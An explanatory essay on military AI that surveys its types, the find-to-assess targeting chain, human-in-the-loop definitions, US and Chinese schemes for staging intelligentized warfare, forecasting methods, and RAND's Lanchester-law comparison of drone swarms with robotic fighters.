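# Forecasting the stages of military AI and comparing its risks with those of civilian AI

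## What military AI is and what it is compared with

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from software that drafts memos to a missile that picks its own target. Analysts, governments and armed forces divide its development into stages and try to predict when each will come. They also disagree about its dangers. Some regard them as new, while others see the same dangers as in any AI whose mistakes can kill, but in harsher conditions. Both the forecasts and the judgments about danger depend on what the term covers.

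AI has no agreed definition. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center white paper by a Harvard study group, defines it as any digital or physical system that can do what normally requires human intelligence, such as perceiving, learning, reasoning and deciding. This definition covers two quite different technologies. *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024) describes the older one as a set of if-then rules that human experts write in advance. Missile guidance and autopilots still rely on such rules. The newer one is machine learning, in which developers run an algorithm over sample data and the program derives its own rules. Machine learning handles photographs, speech and other messy data far better, but it is harder to explain and can fail on inputs that differ from its training data.

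### The main kinds

Much military AI resembles what any large employer uses. GenAI.mil, a portal the US Department of Defense opened in December 2025, gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to the commercial language models Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, mostly for back-office work (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Logistics software is much older. In the late 1980s the United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which worked out how to move people and supplies. The Belfer Center considers it the first significant AI the US military fielded.

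Programs for intelligence analysis turn raw data into a picture of what is happening. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Wood, Robbins and colleagues write in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that its vision models pick out vehicles, buildings and changes in terrain, its language models search text for signs of hostile intent, and users can set rules that trigger an alert or ask questions in plain English. They acknowledge that much of this account comes from Palantir's own marketing.

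A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. It is not sharply distinct from intelligence analysis, which Wood and colleagues treat as one branch of decision support. In practice, intelligence analysis produces findings such as "there is a vehicle here", while other decision-support systems produce recommendations such as "strike this building first". Israel's Gospel produces recommendations. It processes drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data, and proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets, which Israel says a human must always approve. Wood and colleagues observe that even if an analysis program and a targeting program make the same mistake equally often, the targeting program will do more harm because of what people do with its output.

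Planning and command aids help a headquarters run a whole operation. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Delta now combines drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots, and tracks whose drone is where.

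Cyber tools are the hardest kind of military AI to illustrate because armed forces seldom describe the ones they use. Madhavan and Sahu consider AI defences effectively the only way to detect and respond to network attacks in real time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, demonstrated such tools publicly in 2016 with the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which rival programs found and patched software flaws without human help.

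The last category is autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons have existed for decades. For example, the Israeli Harpy searches for radars and makes the final choice of target itself, within limits that its designers and operators set beforehand.

### From detection to strike

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, and the debate about autonomy is largely about whether a person or a machine performs each one. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

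Suppose an army is looking for a missile launcher hidden in a wood. Analysts find it when something in a satellite image looks like a launcher. They fix it by pinpointing its location and confirming what it is, then track it so that they do not lose it when it moves. In the "target" step, commanders decide whether to attack, with which weapon, and whether the harm they expect to civilians is lawful and acceptable. The "engage" step is the strike itself. Afterwards, somebody assesses whether the launcher is out of action, what else the weapon hit, and whether to strike again.

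AI can help at every step. A vision model can scan thousands of images for launchers and leave the analyst a few dozen to check. Other software can match the image with a radar return or an intercepted call, or follow the vehicle from one camera to the next. At the decision step, a program can rank this launcher against other targets, propose a weapon and estimate the damage to the surroundings. Guidance software can steer the weapon on its final approach, and image comparison can help to assess the damage afterwards. Wood and colleagues list damage assessment among the jobs developers have in mind for autonomous combat aircraft.

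Most public debate is about selecting and attacking targets, but Grand-Clément counts 18 military tasks that come before this, in command, information management, logistics and training. She suggests that AI may spread more easily in these earlier tasks because it is less visible there and decision makers find it less controversial. Errors in these tasks can still affect the attack. If software misidentifies a timber lorry as a launcher at the start and nobody notices, the attack can kill the driver even if the tracking is flawless and the weapon hits what its operators aimed at.

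### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the person's role in such a sequence. With a human in the loop, the software proposes each action and a person must approve it before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system follows criteria that people set earlier, and nobody watches it or can stop it. Madhavan and Sahu pair the phrases with the labels semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous.

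American policy uses similar categories but defines them more sharply. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in US weapons, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon therefore counts as autonomous even if a human on the loop can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator who sends a drone against a particular formation of enemy tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead tells it to find and attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

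According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the American categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the technology is. A fairly simple anti-radar missile can thus be an autonomous weapon while a far more capable language model is not. CSIS argues that this reading is too narrow in one respect. If command software can pick the targets and send the drones, then the software itself selects and engages, and the directive should treat it as a weapon. The question is still open, since a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

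Outside the United States the wording varies, and states have not agreed on an international definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that people routinely conflate the narrower terms. An especially common mistake is to assume that US policy requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the original 2012 directive neither contained that phrase nor banned autonomous weapons. It required developers to pass a demanding senior review, with exemptions for some systems, including cyber weapons.

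The loop terms have two further limitations. First, a weapon can move from one category to another in mid-flight. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that is meant to keep a drone on course for its target after jamming has cut the pilot's link. If the pilot had already chosen that target, the drone would still be semi-autonomous under the American definition, even though nobody could call it back. Second, the terms describe a procedure without specifying how much judgment the person exercises. An officer is in the loop whether they have a few seconds or a whole afternoon for each recommendation. Wood and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, and add that merely being shown a recommendation can incline people to agree with it.

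### Where things stand in late 2026

Office software and decision support have reached mass use in the US forces, while autonomous weapons are attracting money and new organisations faster than states can agree on rules. Harper quotes a Pentagon official who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure from the same month. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven, a Palantir platform for intelligence and targeting, grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credits it with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, but that figure doesn't show how many were the right targets. CSIS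 estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, though a single small drone can still need three to six people. CSIS is inconsistent about how far autonomy has gone there, writing in one place that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and in another that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring US drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and a later memo set near-term deadlines for building it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that on November 21 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons failed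 to authorise treaty negotiations. Government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

### The civilian comparison

High-stakes civilian AI is civilian AI whose errors can kill or seriously harm people. Medicine is the usual comparison with military AI. A missed tumour or a wrong dose can kill, and a trained professional makes the decision with a machine's advice, as when a program marks a shadow on a scan and a radiologist judges whether it is cancer. The models are also similar. Developers train image-recognition networks on X-rays much as they train them on satellite photographs, and language models can summarise both patient notes and intelligence reports. Wood and colleagues name medicine as the most notable field outside the armed forces for decision-support systems. Driving and aviation are other comparisons,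 driving because the machine may have to act within a second and aviation because investigators have long studied its accidents.

The likeness has limits. A diagnostic program that works as intended helps the patient, but a weapon that works as intended may kill the person it is aimed at, so a death is not in itself a sign of error. Military systems also face an opponent who wants them to fail, which diagnostic programs do not. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. The Belfer Center notes that the European Union's AI Act also separates the two fields by excluding systems intended exclusively for military use.

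A fair comparison has to match similar systems. Wood and colleagues argue that an objection to one system often fails against another, so people should name the system they mean instead of debating "AI" in general. For example, facial recognition may serve some ethnic groups worse than others. That concern has little relevance to a program that transcribes intercepted speech, but such a program may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between military and civilian AI. Software that predicts when an engine part will wear out came to the armed forces from civil aviation, and much of its risk is the same in both settings. A target-recommendation system is better compared with a program that recommends a diagnosis or a treatment.

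The first of two questions is whether anyone can forecast the stages of military AI. A stage is a period or level of development defined by what AI can do, what it is allowed to do, or how widely it is used. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Grand-Clément, for instance, mapped what experts thought would be technically feasible by about 2035 but set aside how far armed forces would adopt it.

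The other question is whether the risks of military AI differ from those of high-stakes civilian AI in kind, in size or only in setting. A difference in kind would be a danger with no real counterpart in a hospital. The obvious candidate is escalation, in which a machine's error or speed helps to draw states into a larger war. The difference is one of size if the same failure happens more often or kills more people at a time. It is one of setting if the failure and its rate are the same, but records are secret, time is short and nobody can go back to check. Armed forces might reduce a risk that differs only in setting by adopting hospital practices, such as trials before use and error reporting afterwards, but a risk that medicine has never faced would need its own rules.

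## What counts as a stage of military AI

To check a forecast about the next stage of military AI, we need to know what would count as reaching it. Writers define stages in four main ways. Some treat them as eras of warfare, each beginning when a new technology becomes the chief means of winning. Others define them by human control, meaning what a person must do, or can still do, before a machine acts. A third group looks at whether AI makes decisions in a single fight (tactical), in a campaign, or over the war as a whole (strategic). Engineers and procurement officials tend to define stages by how mature a technology is and how much of the force uses it.

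### China's three eras

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has built its planning around eras of warfare. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a Japanese defence ministry study first published in 2020, Iida starts from a 2013 PLA textbook that names materials, energy and information as the three elements of war. In mechanized warfare, an army wins by using materials and energy to destroy people and equipment. In informatized warfare, it wins through information, for example by paralysing the enemy's chain of command with a cyberattack. Intelligentized warfare relies mainly on AI. According to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Chinese theorists also place each era in a different "space", first physical, then informational, then cognitive. Complex thinking and good decisions count most in the cognitive space.

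The same words also describe what an army owns, so an army can be intelligentized without having fought an intelligentized war. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of more than 100 Chinese articles, defines mechanization as acquiring modern weapons in quantity and informatization as connecting those weapons and extracting digital data from them. Intelligentization means using AI to manage that data and automate the weapons.

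China's target dates apply to the military as a whole, and none of them is a date for completing intelligentization. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that the PLA would basically achieve mechanization by 2020, basically complete its modernization by 2035 and become "world-class" by mid-century. The party later added a goal for 2027. Observer Research Foundation's *Mapping the Recent Trends in China's Military Modernisation 2025* (2025) describes it as a goal to "accelerate the integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. This wording doesn't specify an endpoint, so nobody could determine at the end of 2027 whether the PLA had met that part of the goal. The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) interprets the 2027 goals far more concretely, as being able to fight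 and win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year.

Even whether the PLA had met its 2020 target for mechanization was hard to verify. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* recounts that a July 2019 white paper still treated mechanization as unfinished. In November 2020, a month before the deadline, the defence ministry announced that the PLA had "basically" accomplished it. In *Xi Jinping's Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA*, Takagi (2022) inferred from Xi's speeches that parts of the force were still not mechanized.

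### A break or a higher form?

Chinese writers disagree about whether intelligentization breaks with informatization or is its highest form. Those who see a break argue that every major technology produces its own kind of war. As Iida reports, Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University cite gunpowder, which made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete, and the steam engine, which opened the age of warships, tanks and aircraft. They conclude that AI will bring another such revolution. Li Minghai, at the same university, argues from economics. Wars were fought with swords in the age of handcraft and with tanks in the age of industry, so he concludes that an economy in which AI takes over the brain's work of calculation will have its own form of war too.

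The other camp denies that AI is a separate kind of technology. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare". Major General Wang Kebin, whose view appears in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化*, likewise describes intelligentization as the step in China's "information revolution" after digitalization and networking. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a middle position. He agrees that AI is information technology, so a war fought with it is an informatized war, but he thinks AI's effects could rival those of nuclear weapons if it develops far enough.

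Iida traces the disagreement to different expectations about AI. Writers who expect it to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon see a break, while those who expect it to remain an aid to human thinking see continuity. Anyone who adopts one side's definition of the stage is therefore also assuming something about how fast AI will improve.

Official Chinese texts do not clearly define intelligentized warfare. Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) reports that the 2020 strategy textbook from China's National Defense University presents it as the dominant model of future conflict. Yet CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on the concept and has deliberately kept the definitions vague. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey of 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020, found that most writers did not explicitly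 define it.

The official position is clearer that the PLA should pursue the three in parallel rather than in sequence. The PLA took up mechanization in the 1950s and added informatization in the 1990s. In 2020 Xi added intelligentization, and General Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, explained that the PLA would move from developing them gradually, one after another, to "integrated development" of all three. Writers in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, defended the change by pointing to Syria, where they said cheap pickup trucks and stealth aircraft were fighting in the same war. The five-year plan that Beijing published in March 2026 again calls for developing the three together, according to the translation in EUCLERA's *15th Five Year Plan*. Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, lists unmanned and intelligent warfare among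 the items that appear in such a plan for the first time under Xi, but warns that every five-year plan contains objectives that are not met within its five years.

This is consistent with the account by Wang and colleagues, in which each stage builds on the one before. AI has little to manage until weapons produce data, but some units can reach that point while others are still waiting for modern vehicles. This complicates forecasting, because saying that an army has "entered" the last era tells us very little if it can be in all three at once.

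### The test for a military revolution

American analysts have their own way of asking whether a new era has begun. In the 1980s Soviet theorists wrote that the United States, by joining long-range sensors to precision weapons, was undermining the massed forces on which Soviet plans against NATO depended. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, developed this into the general idea of a revolution in military affairs. Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, set out a test with four elements:

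- technological change, meaning that the new tools exist;
- systems development, in which armed forces build those tools into a significant number of military systems;
- operational innovation, or new ways of fighting with them;
- organizational adaptation, meaning new kinds of unit and command.

Each element is necessary and none is sufficient. Together they must also raise military effectiveness dramatically, often tenfold or more.

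Krepinevich counts perhaps ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century, and the gap between invention and effect could be long. Roger Bacon's recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267. Cannon appeared in significant numbers about sixty years later, but they did not begin to force large numbers of besieged cities to surrender until the 1420s. By contrast, nuclear weapons, the missiles to carry them, and the accompanying doctrine and organizations were all developed within about fifteen years.

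Daniels (2022), in the CSET essay *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, applied the four elements to the United States and China and concluded that AI did not yet meet the test. The technology was advancing fast but unevenly, and it often failed outside its training conditions. Armed forces were building it into many systems, but progress was "broader than it is deep". Operational concepts in both countries still rested on familiar ideas, such as long-range fires in the American case and control of information in the Chinese one. Neither country had reorganized its forces around AI. Daniels considered the gaps in concepts and organization the most important, and used aircraft carriers as an example. The American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft, but the Americans gained a decisive advantage by working out better ways to organize and use them. In a longer paper,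 *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels judged that AI was more likely in the near term to complete the older revolution of sensors and precision weapons than to start a new one.

Some of this is now out of date. Maven's growth and the new Autonomous Warfare Command have changed both systems and organization since Daniels wrote. On operations, Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that a *PLA Daily* commentary called the war a "turning point" and the first in which AI played a part in the entire cycle of operations. That claim calls for some caution because the commentary was urging the PLA to adopt AI faster. The older revolution also already promised faster finding and hitting of targets, and Daniels notes that connecting "sensors to shooters" has been an American goal since the Gulf War. The Iran campaign therefore fits the longer paper's prediction at least as well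 as it fits a new revolution.

History also suggests waiting before declaring a revolution. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, which disputes that drones are one, cites six earlier declarations that the political scientist Stephen Biddle considered premature, including those for dynamite, the machine gun and the atom bomb. Krepinevich does treat nuclear weapons as a revolution, but he counts the missiles, doctrine and organizations as well as the bomb. The test works much better in hindsight than as a forecast, because observers can see the new machines long before they can know whether those machines have made the old ways of fighting obsolete.

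### How much control people keep

The best-known scheme has three levels of decreasing human control: in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. Chinese writers have proposed finer steps. The *PLA Daily* article that discussed Syria lists five modes that the PLA would gradually introduce for unmanned vehicles, aircraft and boats: direct human operation, human assistance, human authorization, full autonomy and machine "self-adaptation". The last seems to describe a machine that changes its own behaviour, which the loop terms don't cover.

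Lawyers and commanders can apply this scheme to a single weapon on a single mission, which makes it practical for writing rules. It is weaker as a scale of progress, because the crew of a weapon with both supervised and automatic modes can move it up a stage by turning a switch, and back down an hour later, without any change in the technology. A forecast that armed forces will take people out of the loop by a certain year is therefore largely a forecast about what commanders will permit.

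### Which decisions AI takes

According to Iida's summary, Yuan Yun and co-authors at the PLA's Academy of Military Science proposed in 2019 that AI's authority should depend on the level of the decision. At the tactical level, they argue, AI reacts far faster than people do, so it should have command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, where a slow human response can mean failure. The exceptions are politically sensitive cases, special objectives and complex environments, where people should command directly. At the campaign level, officers could give AI part of the work of planning operations, assigning duties, selecting targets and allocating resources. At the strategic level, AI should only assist, however good it becomes, and people should keep control of personnel, of when to start and stop fighting, and of weapons that can cause mass casualties.

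The exceptions are hard to apply. Somebody has to recognise that an incoming aircraft is politically sensitive before a person can take over, and that may use up the seconds that delegation was supposed to save. If software identifies these cases instead, it determines when people can take over. The levels also overlap, since Yuan and co-authors list target selection under both tactics and campaigns.

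Three months earlier, Li Minghai went further in the same newspaper, describing three kinds of "intelligentized decisions". In human-machine decisions, people supply creativity and flexibility while machines process the data. In "cloud brain" decisions, a network that links scattered units gathers information, helps to command them, and can reconfigure itself after a cyberattack. In "neural network decisions", AI with a deepened self-awareness would make strategic choices entirely without people. Li makes this third kind conditional on further advances in the technology. It does not exist today, although most modern AI already uses neural networks in the ordinary sense.

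Yuan and co-authors recommend what armed forces should allow, while Li predicts what machines will be able to do. Both could be right if AI becomes capable of strategic decisions and governments still refuse to let it make them. Official Chinese opinion is closer to Yuan's position. A study of *PLA Daily* published by War on the Rocks found that the number of articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, while its writers kept insisting on human command. Because *PLA Daily* is an official organ, this is evidence of what the PLA is prepared to endorse in public, but not of what officers privately believe or what they would do in a war they were losing.

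### How mature the technology is and how far it has spread

Engineers rate a technology's maturity using technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed only the basic principles. At level 8, a complete system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked in real operations. Chinese drone swarms fall somewhere in the middle. Wang and colleagues cite a state television report from January 2026 in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones that divided tasks among themselves. They still judge swarms to be under development because so much of the Chinese research they reviewed deals with unsolved problems such as planning paths and allocating targets.

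The spread of military AI needs its own measures. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, criticises American procurement for favouring accuracy and reliability over cost per effect, the time it takes to field an improved version and the pace of production. Thousands of drones with mediocre software may matter more than one excellent prototype. But AI does not always have to spread widely to matter. Takagi points out that only a small part of the German army was mechanized in 1940, when it defeated France in 42 days, and suggests that the PLA could likewise gain a great deal from intelligentizing a small part of its force.

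### Three hard cases

Some weapons and practices fit these schemes badly. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, has been on US warships since about 1980, and the Harpy, which hunts radars, is also decades old. Other examples are the Ukrainian module that keeps a drone on target after jamming cuts the pilot's link, and the practice of giving an officer a few seconds to approve each target a machine proposes.

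| Case | Era | Human control | Level of decision | Maturity and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship gun or radar-hunting munition | Before the AI era | Most advanced stage | Tactical | Mature for decades |
| Drone that loses its link | Mixed | Changes in mid-flight | Tactical | On the market |
| Targets approved in seconds | AI era | Least advanced stage | Unclear | In wide use |

The human-control scheme misplaces the ship gun because it measures how much freedom a machine has but not how difficult its task is. In automatic mode the gun needs nobody's approval, so it falls in the same stage as a future robot that could search a city for enemy soldiers. But the gun does one narrow job, mostly over open water, against objects whose speed and course make them easy to recognise. Dating by era puts the gun before the age of AI, which is correct as far as the technology goes but hides the fact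 that weapons were choosing targets long before anyone wrote about intelligentization. The level scheme handles the gun well, since missile defence is where Yuan and co-authors would let machines command. A readiness scale correctly rates the gun as mature, but this does not mean that autonomous weapons in general are mature.

The loop terms misclassify the drone in a different way. Under them, a drone goes from the first stage to the last as soon as an enemy jams it, even if the pilot has already made the important decision. The era scheme doesn't clearly assign the drone to a stage, because drones by themselves do not mark an era. A researcher at the Academy of Military Science saw the drone videos from the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia as a possible sign of the coming age of intelligent warfare, though human operators flew many of those drones by remote control.

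The human-control scheme fails completely when officers approve targets rapidly, because it puts this practice at the most cautious stage even if they examine none of the targets. The level scheme does little better. If software proposes several hundred buildings for a month of bombing, each approval looks like a tactical decision, but together the approvals amount to much of a campaign plan, even though officially the software has decided nothing. Counting users or strikes shows how common the practice is, but not who is really choosing the targets.

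### A division by what the AI does

The most useful way to divide military AI for comparing forecasts and risks is by the job it performs. Advisory AI finds, identifies or ranks things and leaves the next step to a person. Autonomous weapons carry out an attack, or the last part of one, without further human action. Planning and command AI arranges the actions of many units over time, whether it drafts a plan for a headquarters or gives orders itself.

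The hard cases become easier to place. The ship gun and the Harpy are weapons that act alone, even though their software is old and simple. So is the drone once it loses its link, although a person may have picked the target. The officer with a few seconds to decide is using AI that advises, but evidence is needed to establish how much the decision depends on the advice. Some products still belong in two groups, such as command software that both picks targets and sends the drones.

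These three kinds of AI overlap in time. The ship guns came into service before most of the software that now advises analysts. The American military was using the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to plan troop movements around 1990, long before vision models could pick out a vehicle in a satellite image. The introduction to Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) describes unmanned systems at the front and algorithms that inform operational and strategic planning as parts of the same current change.

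## How forecasts of military AI are made and how accurate they have been

Forecasters of military AI usually predict either that a machine will be able to do a job by a certain date or that armed forces will be using it. They have predicted the technology fairly well, especially technology that mainly handles information, but have found it much harder to predict what armed forces would do with it. Some of their methods produce a date or a rating that people can check later, while others explore the consequences of a possible future.

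### How analysts make a forecast

Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reviews military technology category by category. For a book published in 2000, he listed 29 technologies, from jet engines and sonar to robotics and computer software, and estimated how much each would improve by 2020. *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* describes how he made these estimates. He started with physics, to see what was possible, then read the scientific and defence literature to learn what researchers were working on, and finally showed his estimates to experts, some of them at American weapons laboratories. He rated the expected progress of each technology. "Moderate" progress meant an improvement of a few percent, or at most about 20 percent. "High" meant roughly 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that armed forces could do important things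 on the battlefield that they could not previously attempt.

This method assumes that laboratories are already working on most of what armed forces will be able to field in 20 years. O'Hanlon considers that reasonable because many defence systems take a couple of decades to develop. Forecasters then use physics to rule out some of the wilder ideas. In the 1990s, for example, some writers expected new sensors to make the oceans "transparent". O'Hanlon rejected this because no electromagnetic wavelength gets more than 100 to 200 metres through water, and sonar was already a mature technology. Going through every category also makes it harder to pick only the exciting ones. The method's weakness is that forecasters who list technologies separately learn little about what happens when somebody combines them.

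Expert panels start from people's judgment instead. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, then revise their own. The output may be a date, a yes or no, or a shared view. The Belfer Center study group worked more informally. It discussed how AI might be used in bargaining and crises between states, and produced findings and policy recommendations. Some researchers argue that the consensus a panel reaches is worth more than the accuracy of its forecast. That may be true for an organisation that needs its departments to plan for the same future, but consensus does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

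There is some evidence on how well panels forecast over long periods, though it comes from medicine. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes a 1981 Delphi study whose panel predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 percent) had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the panel probably had some skill, but 18 predictions are too few to say how much.

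To build a scenario matrix, planners choose two important uncertainties and cross them to get four possible futures, without having to predict which will happen. One axis could be how reliably AI recognises targets, and the other how freely commanders let it attack. One future would then have reliable AI under tight restrictions, and the opposite one would have unreliable AI that commanders let attack freely. Planners can then ask whether buying a certain drone would make sense in all four futures. Nobody can score the matrix afterwards, because it gives no probabilities. At most, one can ask whether what happened resembled any of the four futures.

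In war games and crisis exercises, players decide how to respond to a situation set by the organisers. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The exercises assume that AGI is close or has arrived, and don't forecast when that will be. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and the players had to recommend a course of action to the president.

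The exercise showed which beliefs led to which recommendations. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Players also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims itself, since both turns of the game depended on claims that the players could not verify. The exercise is useful for finding gaps in preparation, but it is not evidence of how likely the Chinese programme is, because the organisers wrote that programme into the scenario.

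Games about weapons have the same limitation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* describes one that compared two American air forces. "Team Doolittle" had the force the US Air Force will have in ten years if its current plans hold. "Team Mitchell" had fewer fighters but more bombers, more radar aircraft and more drones built to fly alongside crewed jets. The players unanimously preferred to fight with the Mitchell force. Their preference is evidence of what experienced people think is useful, given the rules and the enemy that the designers chose. It does not show which force the United States will build, and a co-author of the report on the game said that current plans lead towards the Doolittle force.

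### Reasoning from an assumed end state

Analysts can also skip the question of timing, assume that AI has become very good, and work out what war would be like. Burdette and colleagues at RAND do this in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). They divide war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. For each, they ask what would change if human brainpower were no longer the bottleneck.

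Their argument about quantity rests on a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Suppose that two sides shoot at each other and that each side loses aircraft at a rate equal to the number of enemy aircraft multiplied by their quality, meaning how fast each one can destroy its targets. Solving the two equations together gives the square law:

strength = quality × number²

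The size of a force counts twice because a larger force has more shooters and gives the enemy more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* recounts RAND's example, in which 300 robotic fighters of quality 9 face 950 simpler drones of quality 1.

- Fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

If the two sides fight to the end, the drones win. They destroy all 300 fighters and lose about 646 aircraft, or a little over two for each fighter. About 304 drones survive, which is the square root of the difference between the two strengths. ScienceBlog describes the fighters as able to kill nine enemies for every loss, but in this model they do so only when the two sides have equal numbers.

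The result is close. Since the square root of 9 is 3, the swarm needs more than 900 drones to win, and it has 950. If the fighters had a quality of 10.1 instead of 9, they would win. ScienceBlog's claim that the cheaper swarm wins "every time" is therefore misleading. The equations contain no randomness, so the same numbers always give the same result, but nobody knows the quality of a future aircraft to within ten percent.

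RAND supports the figure of 9 with a case from 1945. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, so three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to match it. The analysts suggest that nine to one is probably about the best any side can do against a sophisticated opponent. The argument depends heavily on this premise, and one aircraft in one war is weak evidence for it. Including cost makes the argument less dependent on that limit. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the same ratio applied to the example, 950 drones would cost as much as about 202 fighters. The drones would then be the better buy until each fighter reached a quality of about 22, the square of 4.7.

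A more serious problem is that the square law may not apply. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), it describes direct fire between two isolated forces that receive no reinforcements. The law also requires that every aircraft can reach the fight and pick out an enemy, and that pilots or software switch to a new target as soon as they destroy the last one. Analysts use a linear law, in which strength is quality multiplied by number, for fights with hand weapons, where soldiers mostly face one opponent at a time, and for indirect fire at targets the shooter cannot see. Under the linear law, the fighters have a strength of 2,700 and the drones 950, so the fighters would win with about 194 left. Long-range missiles could bring a real air battle closer to the linear law if only some of the drones got close enough to shoot.

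Weather, breakdowns, bad intelligence, misjudgments and luck also make the calculation less reliable. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites studies that fit the law to the battles of Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk. All three were mainly ground battles of the Second World War, so even a good fit would be weak evidence about robotic aircraft. The example gives good reason to think that quality has to rise very fast to make up for falling numbers, but it does not establish that cheap drones will win.

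RAND expects AI to help both the side that is hiding and the side that is searching. Software can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, but other software, which RAND calls "fog of war machines", can run decoys, fake radio traffic and time movements for when no satellite is overhead. RAND points out that combining many sensor readings into one correct picture is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns exact answers in the worst case, and companies routinely find good enough solutions to NP-hard problems such as planning delivery routes. RAND argues more convincingly that even a superintelligent machine can't analyse information it doesn't have.

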